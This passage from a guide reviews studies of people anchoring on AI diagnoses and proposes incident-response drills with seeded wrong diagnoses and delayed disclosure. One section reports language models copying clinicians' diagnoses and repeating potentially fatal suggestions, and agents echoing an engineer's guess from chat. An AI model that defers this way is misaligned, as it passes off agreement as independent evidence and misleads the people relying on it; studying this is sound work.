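There is no midpoint between "network fault" and "bad deployment", so a responder cannot move 60% of the way from one diagnosis to the other. A team can ask engineers for probabilities, as in the example above, but asking may prompt them to consider alternatives they would otherwise have ignored. The team can also watch how the engineers investigate.

One way to test for anchoring is to count the hypotheses responders consider. Riddell and colleagues used a similar rule for the reasoning of language models, counting a model as anchored if it had an opportunity to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. They also marked models that planned to check other possibilities but didn't. A team could apply the same rule to what engineers say or type during a drill. It would miss alternatives that engineers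 consider silently, and it would give too good a score to people who jump between causes without finishing testing any of them, as many of the anaesthesia trainees did.

The data sources an engineer opens are easier to record, because the monitoring software can log them. But opening many sources doesn't mean the engineer has checked the diagnosis. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who missed silent defects had often run generic checks that could not have exposed them, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. An engineer could likewise open a dozen graphs at 02:14 without opening the one that divides errors by zone.

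The time to the first discriminating test is more closely tied to the diagnosis. The team has to decide before the drill which observations count. In the checkout incident, the two obvious ones are comparing the start of the errors with the time of the deployment and comparing the zones. Looking at the connection pool doesn't count, because its state fits either cause.

It also matters whether the test worked. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on diagnosing outages in large systems, warns that a search returning no records counts against a hypothesis only if the search covered the right place and period and had permission to see the data. A search that times out establishes nothing. An engineer who searches the network logs for the wrong hour and finds no errors has not run a discriminating test, even if the log of their actions makes it look as though they have.

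Some engineers will never run the test, and dropping them from the results would make the group look faster than it was. If one engineer runs it after three minutes, another after seven and a third not at all, the average without the third is five minutes. The team can include everyone by reporting the share who ran it within ten minutes, which here is two out of three. The team should then ask each engineer what the test showed, since some students in the plant experiments opened the right readings but could not report them correctly.

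### Nurses with good and bad predictions

All these measures need a baseline. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Ohio State University's press release about the study, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), gives the scale as 0 to 10 and says that every case included the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results.

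The display had four versions. The first had no AI. The second added an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, given as a percentage. The third had no prediction but marked the data that the AI classified as relevant, and the fourth had both the prediction and the markings.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Marking the relevant data as well made no significant difference, even when that data did not support the prediction. Rayo says the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the markings. Markings alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

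A loss of 120% sounds impossible, but the percentages don't count misjudged patients. They express the change in nurses' concern relative to how well nurses told emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of three points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 4, that is a loss of 100%, because they are now no more worried about this patient than about one who is safe. A loss of 120% takes the rating down to 3.4. A correct prediction that raises it from 7 to 8.8 is a gain of 60%. (The ratings are invented, but the percentages are close to those in the study.)

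The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy. When those cases came with misleading predictions, nurses consistently got them wrong instead of compensating for the algorithm's weakness. Evaluating the nurses and the AI separately would not have revealed this danger. The follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and the researchers do not think laziness explains the result.

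Morey, Rayo and Woods want teams to test strong, mediocre and poor AI output separately, because an average over all cases mostly reflects the AI's usual performance, and a large gain on common cases can hide a collapse on rare ones. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method measures how people and machine perform together as cases get harder, so that testers can anticipate what will happen in situations they did not test. Including mediocre output helps with this by showing whether performance declines gradually or suddenly.

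The three researchers also write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. That seems to conflict with the pathology study, in which experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But they relied less on it in general, which is different from spotting its errors, and someone who relies less on every prediction also benefits less from the good ones.

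Most of the participants were undergraduates with limited clinical training, so experienced staff may not show losses of the same size. Joint Activity Testing is also slow, expensive and hard to plan, as its inventors acknowledge. A company with several on-call teams could still run a smaller version.

### A drill with seeded errors

Engineers usually stage software incidents through fault injection, which means deliberately breaking something in a test copy of the system. *ARGUS* describes ten such scenarios in a test system resembling an industrial partner's development environment. The scenarios tested an AI agent's diagnoses, but a company could use similar ones to test human responders.

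A test could have 24 responders each work through six staged incidents, two with no diagnostic agent, two with a right diagnosis given at the start, and two with a wrong diagnosis given at the start. Across responders, each incident should appear equally often in all three conditions, because otherwise the incidents with wrong diagnoses might just be the hard ones. The order of the conditions should be random, because people get better with practice and worse when they are tired.

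Teams will be most tempted to leave out the condition without AI. The trial of doctors who used ChatGPT-4o had no such condition.

A wrong diagnosis has to be plausible, and the telemetry must contain evidence against it. The best wrong diagnoses come from the agent itself, so if it misdiagnoses a staged incident during preparation, the team can save that answer for the test. If people have to write the wrong diagnoses, those diagnoses should match the correct ones in length, format and stated confidence, or responders will learn to recognise the fakes. A company that wants to follow the advice about mediocre output can add a fourth condition, such as a diagnosis that correctly reports an exhausted connection pool but does not say what exhausted it.

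Responders should know before the drill that the agent can be wrong and that some errors may be deliberate, but not which ones. Whoever runs the drill should record whether responders found the true cause, how long they took to run the first test that could distinguish the agent's diagnosis from other causes, and whether they rejected a wrong diagnosis before acting on it or only after the fix had failed. The timing of the rejection matters because people are much better at noticing a visible failure, such as a failed rollback, than an error in a diagnosis they haven't yet acted on.

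The organisers should debrief responders only after all six incidents. If they reveal the first seeded error immediately, the remaining drills will test people who have just been warned about wrong diagnoses. They should identify every wrong diagnosis and show the evidence against it, so that nobody goes back on call believing something false about the system. They should also ask what the responder saw and thought at the time. Responders need to keep the scenarios to themselves until their colleagues have finished. Managers should not use the results to rank responders, because engineers who fear for their reputations will check things in a drill that they would never check on call at night.

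### Reading the results

Here are some invented results, where solving a drill means identifying the true cause within 30 minutes.

| Condition | Drills solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 29 of 48 | 60% |
| Right diagnosis | 43 of 48 | 90% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 17 of 48 | 35% |

Wrong diagnoses lowered the share of solved drills by 25 percentage points compared with no AI. The gap between wrong and right diagnoses was 54 points, but more than half of that came from right diagnoses helping responders.

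For a rough 95% interval, we first need the standard error of the difference:

√(0.604 × 0.396/48 + 0.354 × 0.646/48) ≈ 0.099

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives about 19 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 44 points. The wrong diagnoses probably did harm, but it could have been slight or very large.

This calculation treats the 96 drills as if 96 different people had done them, but each responder did two in each condition, and a good engineer will tend to solve both. A better method is to calculate each responder's difference between conditions. Someone who solved both drills without AI and one with a wrong diagnosis has a difference of 50 points. The average of the 24 differences is still 25 points, but the interval now depends on how much the differences vary. It would run from about 4 to 46 points if their standard deviation were 50 points, and from about 8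 to 42 if it were 40. Neither calculation accounts for there being only six incidents, so one unusually misleading diagnosis might explain much of the loss.

Most on-call teams are much smaller than this. Eight engineers might solve 10 of 16 drills without AI and 6 of 16 with a wrong diagnosis, also a difference of 25 points, but the rough interval would run from −9 to 59. Such a team can't tell whether the agent's mistakes hurt its engineers on average. It can still learn a lot by watching where the engineers looked, or pool its results with those of other teams.

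An overall average would hide the incidents in which the agent makes things worse. If the agent is right in 80% of incidents, these results imply that engineers with the agent would solve about 79% of all incidents (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 35%), compared with 60% alone.

The loss of 25 points proves only that wrong diagnoses hurt responders, not that responders anchored. Each drill's records help explain how the diagnoses hurt them. A responder who accepted the diagnosis without running a discriminating test stopped searching too early. One who ran the test, reported the result correctly and still blamed the deployment either gave the diagnosis too much weight, which is anchoring in the strict sense, or deferred to the agent because it was a machine. To separate those two explanations, the company could give some responders the same wrong diagnosis later, or attribute it to a colleague.

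### What people carry from one drill to the next

In this design, the same people work with and without the agent, so one drill can affect the next. The plant students who had already seen one wrong diagnosis were much less likely to follow another, so a responder's second seeded error is not the same test as the first. A seeded error can also affect a later drill without AI, because an engineer who has just been misled may check everything more carefully.

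Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this problem. They divide an algorithm's effect into parts, which the following invented numbers illustrate.

| Engineers' experience with the agent | Incidents solved |
|---|---|
| Have never had it | 60% |
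| Have it for the first time | 75% |
| Have had it for months and still do | 65% |
| Had it for months and have just lost it | 50% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 15 points. The habituation effect, the change that comes from getting used to the agent, is a loss of 10 points, which leaves an overall gain of 5. The skilling effect, the difference between people who have lost the agent and people who never had it, is also a loss of 10 points, which suggests that the engineers' own skills have declined. A one-day drill with people new to the agent would measure roughly the 15-point gain but neither of the losses.

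Wang and Baiocchi show that randomly deciding in each case whether to provide the algorithm can give a biased estimate of its overall effect. If engineers defer to an agent more each time they use it, they will defer less in a trial that provides it only half the time than they would on the job. Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people use the algorithm throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop at different times. This design needs many participants, so for small groups they suggest assigning each person to always or never have the algorithm. That gives an unbiased estimate of the overall effect but cannot separate its parts.

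A company with 24 responders could compare 12 who have the agent in every drill with 12 who never do. But differences in ability between the two groups would add noise, which comparing each responder with themselves avoids. If the company keeps the original design, it should at least report each responder's first seeded error separately from the second.

### Too many seeded errors

Half of the agent's diagnoses in the six drills are wrong, whereas the shop's agent is wrong in only 20 of every 100 incidents. Responders who see errors as often as they do in the drills will soon start looking for them.

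Research on visual search shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises studies in which searchers found a smaller share of targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary searches. Adding 50 searches with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, helped them find more Ts in the ordinary searches, with hardly any false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the extra searches helped because they made targets seem more common, not because of the feedback.

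Finding a letter is much simpler than diagnosing an outage, but a drill full of seeded errors could easily have a similar effect. The engineers would catch mistakes they would miss on an ordinary night, and the company would underestimate how often they anchor. That effect might be welcome in training, but Becker and colleagues also found that the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target that appeared often in the extra searches. Practice at rejecting diagnoses that wrongly blame deployments may therefore not help engineers reject one that wrongly blames the database.

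Making the errors as rare as they are in real life would require more drills for the same precision. With one wrong diagnosis in five, each of the 24 responders could still do six drills, four with a right diagnosis, one with a wrong diagnosis and one without AI. That would leave only 24 results with a wrong diagnosis and 24 without AI. If responders solved 9 and 15 of these respectively, the difference would again be 25 points, but the rough interval would run from −2 to 52. Getting back to 48 results in each of those conditions would take 12 drills per person, or six hours at half an hour each. Spreading the drills over several months would be easier on the engineers and make the seeded errors harder to anticipate.

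Airports go further and test screeners during real work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Some of the resulting images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective. Having a diagnostic agent give fake diagnoses during real outages would be a bad idea, even though it would avoid the artificiality of drills. A screener who spots a fake gun learns at once that it was a test and moves on to the next bag, but an engineer who believes a fake diagnosis may spend 20 minutes rolling back a harmless deployment while customers still cannot pay.

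## Deciding when to show the AI's diagnosis

At 02:14 the shop's agent has finished its diagnosis and the on-call engineer has just opened the ticket. The ticket can show the diagnosis immediately or hide it until the engineer has written down their own. Hiding it at first is called delayed disclosure, and it is the most obvious defence against anchoring on an AI's answer. Experiments on delayed disclosure seem to contradict one another, but differences in how often the AI was right explain much of the disagreement.

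A team can choose between four timings.

| Timing | What it protects | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | Speed, and responders whose own first hunch would be wrong | None |
| Responder first | The responder's own judgement | Between nothing and a minute and a half per case in trials with clinicians |
| Both independently, then compared | The responder's judgement and the AI's | The same, plus the time to compare two answers |
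| AI on request | The attention of responders who don't need help | None, unless the responder asks |

The second and third timings look the same to the engineer, who writes a guess and then reads the agent's diagnosis. They differ in whether the agent reads the guess before it answers.

Showing the AI's diagnosis only on request is appealing because it reserves help for engineers who are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a report on a medical meeting, describes a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard to show AI help only to clinicians who are unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve performance on average because the radiologists gave it too little weight. It worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. But an engineer who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help, and the programmers studied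 by Dissanayake and colleagues were often highly confident when they had missed a defect.

### Seventy physicians and a strong AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared two of these timings with 70 American physicians. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own analysis of the case and then compare it with the physician's.

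Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its reply and decided whether to change them.

| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
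| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The 75% is the second group's score before they consulted the AI. Scores were clearly higher with both orders. The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 points in favour of AI first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

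AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. These are the parts of an answer that a responder acts on, so the result deserves some weight, but it is a secondary comparison based on four of the 19 available marks.

Answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

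Both the paper and its 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, give the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 87% is the average, and the 90% is probably the median, which the paper gives elsewhere as 89.5%. The doctors' scores are averages, so 87% is the right figure to compare them with. It comes from only 30 of the AI's answers and is not significantly different from the score of either group of doctors who used the AI.

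The AI scored 87% and doctors working alone scored 75%, so almost anything that moved the doctors towards the AI's answers would have raised their scores. Delaying the AI's diagnosis is supposed to help when the AI is wrong, which was rare in this study. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's analyses and did not report separately how each group did when the AI was wrong. Even if 13% of its answers had been plainly wrong, there would have been only about 14 such cases in the AI-first group and 19 in the other.

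The AI-second group, which answered before seeing the AI's analysis, showed some sign of harm. After reading the analysis, its physicians improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Nobody can calculate the same figures for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded an unaided answer. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect because the AI-second group automatically saw a table comparing its answers with the AI's, while the table was optional for the AI-first group.

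### When the advice is wrong

An older experiment shows how a delay can protect people from wrong advice without raising their overall score. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others saw them only after committing to an answer, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

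When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% in the other three designs combined. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. Its figures for cases where the AI was right are rough estimates calculated from the other two rows.

| | No AI | AI shown at once | Commit first, wait or ask |
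|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The designs that slowed people down gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. The AI was right 75% of the time, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

If the same people had used an AI that was right 90% of the time, showing its suggestion at once would have produced 66% correct answers, and the slower designs 63%. The slower designs would have seemed slightly harmful, even though they protected people from wrong advice exactly as well as before. The gap is about the size of the one in Everett's trial, probably by coincidence, since the tasks and scoring have little in common. But the calculation shows why a trial with a strong AI can favour showing the AI's suggestion first, whether or not delay protects anyone. With an AI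 that was right only 40% of the time, as the shop's agent is on the incidents it escalates, the slower designs would have produced 43% correct answers, compared with 34% for showing the suggestion at once. The two approaches produce equally accurate answers when the AI is right about 79% of the time.

Those percentages come from people choosing food for a few dollars, so the 79% is not a reliable estimate for an operations team. The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a written answer to a 30-second wait. None of them came close to undoing the damage from wrong advice. People who saw wrong advice after a delay still did far worse than people who had no AI.

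*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested when to show an AI's assessment to veterinary radiologists. Nineteen radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after entering a provisional answer.

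The red triangle shows anchoring quite directly, because the AI's scores for findings just above and just below 60% are nearly the same. Radiologists who saw the AI's diagnosis first reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. The triangle influenced both groups, but the first group more. The difference was small for findings that would need urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those anyway.

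On findings that experts usually agree about, when radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they were 96% accurate if the AI was right and 62% accurate if it was wrong. When they answered before seeing it, they were 94% and 66% accurate. We would expect this pattern if delay weakens the AI's influence in both directions, but with so few radiologists, the four-point gain on wrong advice could be chance. Overall accuracy was 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. These figures overstate the radiologists' skill, because only about 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%.

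Answering first added no detectable time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But radiologists who answered first changed only 5% of the answers on which the AI disagreed with them. They found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, an engineer who has already settled on a cause may barely consider the agent's diagnosis.

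People don't necessarily ignore delayed advice. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians think aloud while they diagnosed cases with AI advice from the start, with advice after an initial diagnosis, or with none. Physicians who got the advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate. They also studied the case more thoroughly, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. These results may differ from the radiologists' because the physicians could engage with the AI's reasoning, while the radiologists saw a number and a triangle. If so, delayed disclosure suits an agent that shows its evidence better than one that only names a cause.

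A team could also show the diagnosis immediately and give people longer to think about it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people online to predict whether students would pass a class, with an AI's prediction in view throughout. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction in eight of the 36 questions. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the AI's other predictions however long they had, so the extra time did not make them more likely to reject predictions in general.

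The increase only just reached statistical significance, and having 25 seconds instead of ten is very different from having time to investigate an outage. A second experiment gave people more time when the AI was less confident. According to the paper, this helped them reject incorrect low-confidence predictions, but overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time.

### Why early suggestions sometimes help

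Early advice can also prevent errors. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues report a randomised trial with computer-simulated patients in which early suggestions made family doctors more accurate. A follow-up, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), cites research showing that the first hypotheses to come to mind strongly affect accuracy. This finding underlies both the worry about anchoring and the case for early advice. If a doctor who doesn't consider the right disease early is unlikely to find it later, help should arrive before the doctor settles on a first impression.

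That argument applies to engineers too. The checkout engineer who had no agent suspected the deployment within moments, and an early mention of the network would have helped a lot. Delaying the agent's diagnosis protects people who would have had a good idea by themselves, but it does much less for someone whose first idea is the same wrong one the agent has, which is quite likely at the shop.

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments on teams making predictions. Teams made better decisions when they received an algorithm's advice early, because they adopted it more readily. But they also put less effort into working out the situation together, and when the algorithm was poor, the combination made their decisions worse. These experiments resemble a group of responders on a call more closely than the others do, and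 their results fit the calculation from the meal experiment, in which the best timing depended on the AI's accuracy.

According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies of people working with AI in health care found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. This may be weaker evidence for showing the AI's diagnosis first than it appears, because a handover is not necessarily the same as writing down a guess and then comparing it with the AI's.

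The trials agree more than their main findings suggest. Early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and the responder would have been wrong. Everett's AI was usually right. The direct evidence that delaying advice helps people reject it when it is wrong comes mainly from Yin and colleagues and the meal experiment, with weak support from the study of radiologists.

### When the AI anchors on the human

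When the responder goes first, the AI's analysis can lose its independence if it sees the responder's answers before it finishes. In Everett's trial, the instructions told the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but the researchers suspected from the transcripts that it was not doing so. They compared 29 analyses that the AI wrote after seeing a doctor's answers with 29 that it wrote about the same cases without seeing any. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 analyses (48%) when it had seen the answers and in one (3%) when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

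The size of the effect is uncertain because the 58 analyses covered only two patients and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger experiment, which gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first worked alone, then received the case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

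When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Some of that gain must come from copying the list. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and 14 of the 21 configurations did significantly worse. The older GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting did not drop at all.

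GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that expert reviewers had judged potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at the high setting repeated 11%. A newer agent may therefore be much harder to sway, but a team shouldn't assume so without testing its own.

Many agents can read the incident chat, so an on-call engineer's first guess can influence the AI's diagnosis even if nobody pastes it into a prompt. If the first message says "Bad deploy, rolling back", the agent may make a well-argued case for a bad deployment, and the team will take it as a second opinion.

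Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When the shop's agent worked alone and blamed the deployment, the probability that the deployment was at fault rose from 50% to 69%. Suppose that after reading the engineer's message, the agent blames the deployment in 97% of the incidents that a deployment caused and in 80% of the others. The probability then rises only to 55% when the agent blames the deployment. These rates are invented, but any agent's diagnosis becomes weaker evidence if the agent tends to agree with people.

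Withholding the responder's theory from the agent also has a drawback, since good input made every configuration in Lopez's experiment more accurate. One remedy is to run the agent twice, first without the theory and then with it. The wording matters on the second run. When the researchers told three of the models that the clinician was uncertain, the models regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input.

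### What a minute of delay has to buy

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much time a wrong diagnosis wastes. Suppose that writing a guess takes one minute, about as long as it took Everett's physicians. Suppose also that it has the same effects as in the meal experiment, so engineers follow wrong diagnoses 16 percentage points less often but use right ones five points less often. As before, a right diagnosis saves 20 minutes. The table shows how many minutes the guess saves per incident, on average.

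| | A wrong diagnosis costs 20 minutes | A wrong diagnosis costs 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right in 80% of incidents | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Agent right in 40% of incidents | +0.5 | +3.4 |

For example, the bottom right figure is the 4.8 minutes saved by avoiding wrong diagnoses (0.6 × 0.16 × 50), minus one minute for writing the guess and 0.4 minutes lost by rejecting right diagnoses (0.4 × 0.05 × 20).

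On these assumptions, the shop should make engineers write a guess before seeing the diagnosis only for incidents that its agent escalates, where the diagnosis is wrong more often than not. The effects come from a very different task, so a team that wants to rely on this should measure the effects on its own engineers, using drills with seeded errors.

The minute spent writing a guess often doesn't delay the response. Agents like Amazon's and Anthropic's take around 14 minutes, and an engineer who is already at the keyboard can write the guess while waiting. Without that delay, every figure in the table rises by one minute, and only the top left one stays below zero, at about −0.2.

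### A procedure for outages

The experiments suggest a four-step procedure. None of the experiments involved an outage, so the steps are untested in outages, and the evidence from other settings is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Run the agent without the responder's theory | Fairly good: models copied doctors' diagnoses in two studies |
| Show raw findings at once | Indirect: one experiment with teams and a chatbot |
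| Reveal the diagnosis after a short written guess | Mixed: better accuracy in one trial with physicians, no clear gain in others |
| Skip the delay when harm is mounting | None: a judgement about costs |

The agent should start from the alert itself, with access to the telemetry and the list of recent changes but not to the incident chat or the ticket comments. The system should save the agent's answer with a timestamp. If people know something that the telemetry does not contain, such as maintenance work in one zone that night, they can tell the agent that fact without saying what they think it explains. Once the responder has seen the first answer, the agent can run again with all the information, including the responder's theory, described as tentative.

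Meanwhile the ticket should show the raw findings. In *It Depends on the Timing*, an online experiment on product development, teams made better decisions when a chatbot gave them critical information in the first half of their discussion rather than the second. For the shop, the findings might be the time the errors began, the errors in each zone, the recent changes with their times, and the state of the connection pool.

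This set should be the same for every checkout incident, because an agent that chooses the graphs can steer people, as the AI's markings did in the nursing experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods. The shop's agent would probably have chosen graphs of the connection pool. With a fixed set, the engineer at 02:14 would see, before reading any diagnosis, that the errors started in a single zone and predated the deployment.

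The written guess needs only a likely cause, a rough probability and one observation that would count against it. "Don't know" has to be an acceptable answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to judge in 35% of answers without AI advice and 1% with it. With money at stake, the figures were 39% and 7%. An engineer who admits to not knowing is more likely to wake the network specialist, so it helps to ask for the guess before showing the agent's diagnosis, which makes that admission less likely.

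The diagnosis should appear as soon as the engineer submits their guess, or after one minute if they have written nothing. It should come with its evidence, because delayed advice worked well for the physicians who could examine the AI's reasoning. If several responders are present, each should write a guess separately and keep it private until the diagnosis appears. People probably find it easier to give up a guess that nobody else has read, which matters because the radiologists rarely changed their answers. If the guess and the diagnosis differ, the responder should look for a test that can tell the two apart before acting on either.

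The team needs to agree on a rule for the last step in advance, because nobody will debate it sensibly in the middle of an outage. If harm is growing quickly or can't be undone, as when a patient's oxygen is falling or a fault is deleting records, the ticket should show the diagnosis immediately, and responders should start with whatever measure would limit the damage under any likely cause. The checkout incident is bad but steady, so a minute spent writing adds one minute of lost sales, compared with 20 for a mistaken rollback.

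People may also rely on the AI most in these incidents, as the pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues did under time pressure. If two responders are available, one can act on the diagnosis at once, so no time is lost, while the other looks at the raw findings and writes down a guess before reading the diagnosis.

A company can also use the saved guesses to calculate the overturn rate for real incidents, provided it records which diagnosis the responder acted on and what the true cause was.

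## Deciding how many hypotheses to show

The ticket can show one cause or several, no matter when the diagnosis appears. At 02:14 the shop's agent is 80% confident that the deployment caused the incident, which leaves a 20% chance of another cause. If the ticket lists only the deployment, the engineer can't tell from it what else might be wrong. Doctors handle this problem by writing a differential, a list of possible causes of the findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Suppose the agent's differential gives a network fault 10%, a slow database 6% and everything else 4%.

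| Possible cause | What it predicts | Cheapest discriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| New code that fails to return connections | Errors start after 01:58, in all three zones | Compare the time of the first errors with the time of the deployment |
| A network fault in one zone | Errors in that zone only | Open the graph of errors by zone |
| A slow database | Slow queries from every zone | Look up the query times that the database itself records |

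Any of these causes would exhaust the connection pool, so the agent's main evidence fits all of them. Responders can distinguish them with the tests in the last column, each of which takes about a minute.

The list also includes the network fault. If the rollback fails at 02:34, the engineer can check that fault next instead of running the rollback again. The list gives a prediction for the deployment, as it does for the other causes, so the engineer has a reason to test the deployment as thoroughly as the others. The pilots who chose the computer's route between the thunderstorms did not test that route as thoroughly as the alternatives.

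When an AI's first choice is wrong, the right answer is often further down its ranking. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested models that classify cancers. When a model's first choice was wrong, its list of plausible answers contained the right one 79.7% of the time. That figure means little without the length of the lists, since a list of every possible answer would score 100%. It also doesn't measure whether a doctor would have picked the right entry.

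### How a list can fail

An engineer in a hurry may read only the first hypothesis, and then the list has the same effect as a single diagnosis. Even people who read on can miss the right entry. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 600 people labelled photographs with different kinds of AI help. Some saw the AI's ten best guesses, and when they mislabelled an ordinary photograph, the correct label was on their list 80% of the time.

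The true cause may also be missing. *TSGuard* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses failures of AI workloads in Microsoft's cloud. The system picks a few candidates from a catalogue of known causes and runs a check for each. It correctly diagnosed 42.5% of incidents with one complicated cause, a mismatch between software versions, but none of them after the researchers deleted that cause from the catalogue. The system has a last-resort step that proposes causes from outside the catalogue, and with two simpler causes deleted, it still correctly diagnosed 75% and 94% of the incidents they caused.

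An engineer can consider causes that aren't on the agent's list, but might not think to. The breast-screening readers could also look for cancers that the AI had failed to mark, but they overlooked some.

The entries in a list can also be too similar. "The new code leaks connections", "the release changed the size of the pool" and "the release made queries slower" are all ways the deployment could have caused the incident, and a rollback that didn't fix it would count against all three. Together they cover only the 80% probability that the agent gives the deployment, whereas the three causes in the table cover 96%. Language models may be prone to this. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade magazine, Succi and colleagues found that models were often much better at making a final diagnosis than at keeping a broad range of possible diagnoses open.

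Finally, each hypothesis takes time to read and longer to test, and a long list may encourage the vagabonding that led so many of the anaesthesia trainees to fail.

### Thirteen doctors and a running list

The trial closest to a live incident is *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro published in September 2026. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients voiced by an AI model. The researchers chose difficult cases. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a second AI system listened in. It displayed a list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, updated the list during the conversation, and suggested questions and examinations. In the other 120, the doctors had no help. They could not look anything up in any of the consultations. After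 each one, they submitted up to three diagnoses.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right | 47.8% | 57.0% | 9.2 (−1.0 to 20.1) |
| Right diagnosis in the first two | 57.9% | 70.7% | 12.8 (3.1 to 23.2) |
| Right diagnosis in the first three | 62.3% | 74.6% | 12.3 (2.7 to 22.6) |
| First diagnosis agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% | 17.0 (−2.7 to 36.8) |

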